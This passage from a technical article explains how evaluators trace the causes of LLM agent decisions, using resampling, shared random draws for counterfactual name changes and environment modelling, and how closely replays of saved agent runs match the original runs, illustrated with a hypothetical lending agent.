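s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

At step k the agent receives a state sₖ, which contains its instructions and the history so far. It samples an action aₖ from the model's probabilities for that state, and a tool returns the result oₖ. The outcome y is a score from 0 to 1. The program can intervene on a step in five ways.

| Intervention | What changes | Example with the lending agent |
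|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model chooses its action again | The agent writes a new query |
| Action | The evaluator dictates the action | The query includes a date of birth |
| Observation | The evaluator replaces the tool result | The search finds no court records |
| Context | The evaluator edits the history | The application has another name |
| Policy | Another model takes over | A newer model finishes the case |

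After each intervention, the agent continues on its own. The program repeats this many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. Editing the prompt and running the agent from the start is a context intervention at the first step.

To find the decisive step, the program resamples each step in turn while keeping the earlier steps fixed. Suppose the lending agent summarises the application, writes a search query and then decides. In 30% of runs, it searches for the applicant's name alone, finds a court judgment against someone else and refuses the loan. In the rest, it adds the date of birth to the query and approves. The run under study is one of the refusals.

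| Step resampled | Later steps the agent repeats | Refusals after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Query and decision | 30% |
| Query | Decision | 30% |
| Decision | None | 100% |

The summary seems to matter as much as the query, but only because the agent writes a new query after every new summary. Shah therefore treats as decisive the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the query. Once the agent has searched for the name alone, having it decide again never saves the application.

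The rule's result can depend on the number of runs, a weakness that Shah does not discuss. If the agent approved 1% of the time when it decided again, a small test would still identify the query, but a test with thousands of runs would detect the 1% and identify the decision instead. Setting a minimum effect size would prevent this. Resampling also cannot replace a prompt edit. If the agent searched for the name alone in every run, resampling the query would change nothing, even if a different name would have led to an approval.

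Shah tested the program on two synthetic cases with known answers. In a three-step case, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Resampling one step at a time gave them too much credit in total, so the program also estimates Shapley values. These were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. They added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

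These results show that the calculations work when the steps and outcomes are simple. Shah has not validated the program on real hiring or lending agents, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. The program does not handle tools with lasting side effects, such as one that files a credit check.

### Reusing the same random draws

Resampling shows how often an outcome would occur if the agent repeated the task. An applicant whom the agent refused may instead want to know whether it would have approved her in that same run if she had had another name. This counterfactual concerns a single run, so everything the edit does not affect has to stay the same, including the model's random draws. Coupled sampling uses the same draws for the original and edited prompts.

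Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible next token t, the program takes the logarithm of its probability, adds a random number Uₜ and chooses the token with the highest total:

next token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + Uₜ)

The random numbers follow a distribution that makes the model choose each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. They are background factors in the causal sense, and reusing them after an edit completes the three steps of a counterfactual.

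For a yes-or-no decision, the method is equivalent to drawing one number between 0 and 100 for both versions of the prompt and approving in each version if the number is below that version's approval rate. Suppose the agent approves 30% of the time under the original name and 40% under the new one. If the draw is 35, the agent refuses under the original name and approves under the new one. With shared draws, the two versions disagree 10% of the time, always in favour of the new name, compared with 46% of the time with separate draws.

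If nobody saved the draw, we know from the refusal only that it was at least 30. Ten of the 70 remaining points are below 40, so the new name had a one-in-seven chance of changing the decision. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this kind of inference to reconstruct possible draws from text a model has already written.

Both answers depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers. A different sampler might approve the edited version whenever the draw was 60 or more. It would still approve 40% of the time, but a draw of 35 would now lead to a refusal under both names. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from approval rates alone which counterfactual is right. An evaluator who controls the sampler can look up how it works, but one testing a commercial service usually has to assume how it works.

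Chatzi and colleagues used the method on census records that Llama 3 8B had invented for 114 people, changing each person's sex to see how it affected income. They measured the direct effect by keeping the facts listed between sex and income, such as marital status and occupation, and the total effect by letting the model rewrite those facts. In both tests, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing them would have missed the effect.

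Shared draws also make average effects cheaper to measure. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that sharing draws between two models leaves each model's average score unchanged and affects only how the results pair up. The variance of the difference follows

Var(separate draws) = Var(shared draws) + 2 × Cov

where Cov is the covariance of the two results under shared draws. The same formula applies to two versions of a prompt. With approval rates of 30% and 40%, the variance falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so the evaluator needs only a fifth as many runs of that application. In their own comparisons between models, the team needed up to 75% fewer samples. Sharing draws does not reduce the number of different applicants a test needs.

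Keeping the draws aligned is harder in an agent. If the new name makes the agent write a longer query, every later token gets a random number that the original run used at a different position. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in epidemic simulations, where one extra infection can change the random numbers that later events receive.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) solves this for agents that answer questions by searching. The method ties each random number to a turn, a line and a position within the line, so the two versions use matching random numbers again from the next line or turn. Comparisons were wrong about whether a choice helped or hurt 21.7% of the time with separate draws and 6.9% of the time with shared draws. The team built the method to train agents, but an evaluator could use it to compare an agent's decisions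 with two different names in the prompt. It needs tools that always return the same result for the same query, or saved copies of their results.

### Modelling the agent and its environment together

Some environments have randomness of their own, which the evaluator can neither save nor repeat. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) includes the environment in the causal model. In its example, an operator tells an agent how to configure a mobile network. The agent sends settings to a base station, the network returns data speeds and delays, and the agent writes a report. The operator then asks what the agent would have reported if the request had been different.

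The method has four steps:

1. Save the random draws that the model used to choose the settings and write the report.
2. Infer the network's hidden conditions from the settings and the measured results, using a neural network trained on a simulator.
3. Give the agent the new request with its original draws, and run its new settings in the simulator under the inferred conditions.
4. Have the agent write a report on the simulated results, again with its original draws.

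In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which of three reports was closest to the true counterfactual report. It chose this method's report in 92 cases, one from a fresh run of the full system in 8, and one from a fresh run in the simulator in none. The fresh run of the full system did not need the simulator, but its report was rarely chosen because its random draws differed from those in the true counterfactual.

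The team knew the true counterfactuals only because its "real" network was also a simulation, which it could rerun with the same random seed. The method's simulator was a simplified version of the same software, so the match was probably closer than it would be for a physical network.

Farzaneh and colleagues also generate sets of possible reports. They use cases with known answers to decide how large a set must be for at least one report to be close enough to the truth with a chosen probability. This would be difficult in lending if the agent writes to an employer for a reference, because someone has to model how the employer would have replied about a different applicant, and there are no true counterfactual replies to check the model against. If the agent only searches a database, the evaluator can query it directly and needs no simulator.

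### How closely a replay matches the original run

All these methods require the evaluator to return an agent to an earlier point in its run. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes the usual way, in which a program logs every model response and tool result, replays them up to the chosen point, restores the agent's files and then runs everything live from there.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Liu and Lu measured how well such reconstructions work on 71 archived failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a language model, and counted a replay as a match if it printed the same text, made the same database changes and received the same grade.

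| What had to match | Original settings | Random numbers also reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Text, databases and grade | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and grade | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches under the original settings came from text about when login credentials expired. That text made no difference to the recorded code, but a live agent might have reacted to it. The runs that matched under those settings were also unusually simple. Only 4 of the 24 longest runs matched, and none of the 20 that used several apps did. A lender that tested only runs that replay perfectly could therefore leave out its most complicated applications.

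Even a replay that passes all three checks can differ from the original run in ways the checks miss. In one case, two reconstructions had matching text, databases and grades, but one had reused a single login credential while the other had created 20. When Liu and Lu logged out and tried the first credential again, it still worked in one reconstruction and failed in the other. In a replay with the wrong hidden state, a lending agent might get an error message instead of the credit record it got in the original run.

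Also in November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that the most obvious check, comparing restored copies with one another, can miss such problems. They saved an agent's environment at 24 points, with tools that failed at random, and used a scripted agent instead of a language model. Restored copies behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another, because they all started from the same wrong place in the sequence of random numbers. Saving the correct place in that sequence removed every difference. Comparing final grades would also have missed the problem, because the scripted agent retried each tool until it worked and its grade never changed.

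Commercial model providers add randomness that the evaluator cannot save. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four repeat calls reproduced the original answer, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) found that even at temperature zero, coding agents restarted with the same model took different actions in 90% to 96% of cases on one serving setup and in about half on another. The environments almost always matched, so most of this variation came from running the models.

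Gonuguntla also replaced the model partway through some runs. After an early swap, only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps that followed still matched what happened. Changing a name probably disturbs a run less, but the same problem limits the use of saved tool results. Researchers can reuse them to hold the records fixed when measuring a direct effect, but measuring a total effect requires a fresh run.

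These differences matter most when an evaluator compares an edited replay with the original live run. Suppose a lending agent approved 600 of 1,000 applications in the live run. Replaying them produces 575 approvals under the original names, perhaps because some login sessions have expired, and 570 under new names. The names account for at most half a percentage point of the drop, but an evaluator who compared only the edited replay with the live run would attribute all 3 points to them.

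The evaluator should therefore restore the same saved state for both names and compare the two replays. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control to test whether a different action would have prevented an agent's failure. It scores each changed action against a placebo continuation from the same restored state. Provider randomness can still change individual decisions in either replay. Many runs will average it out, but they will not show whether a particular applicant would have got the loan under another name.
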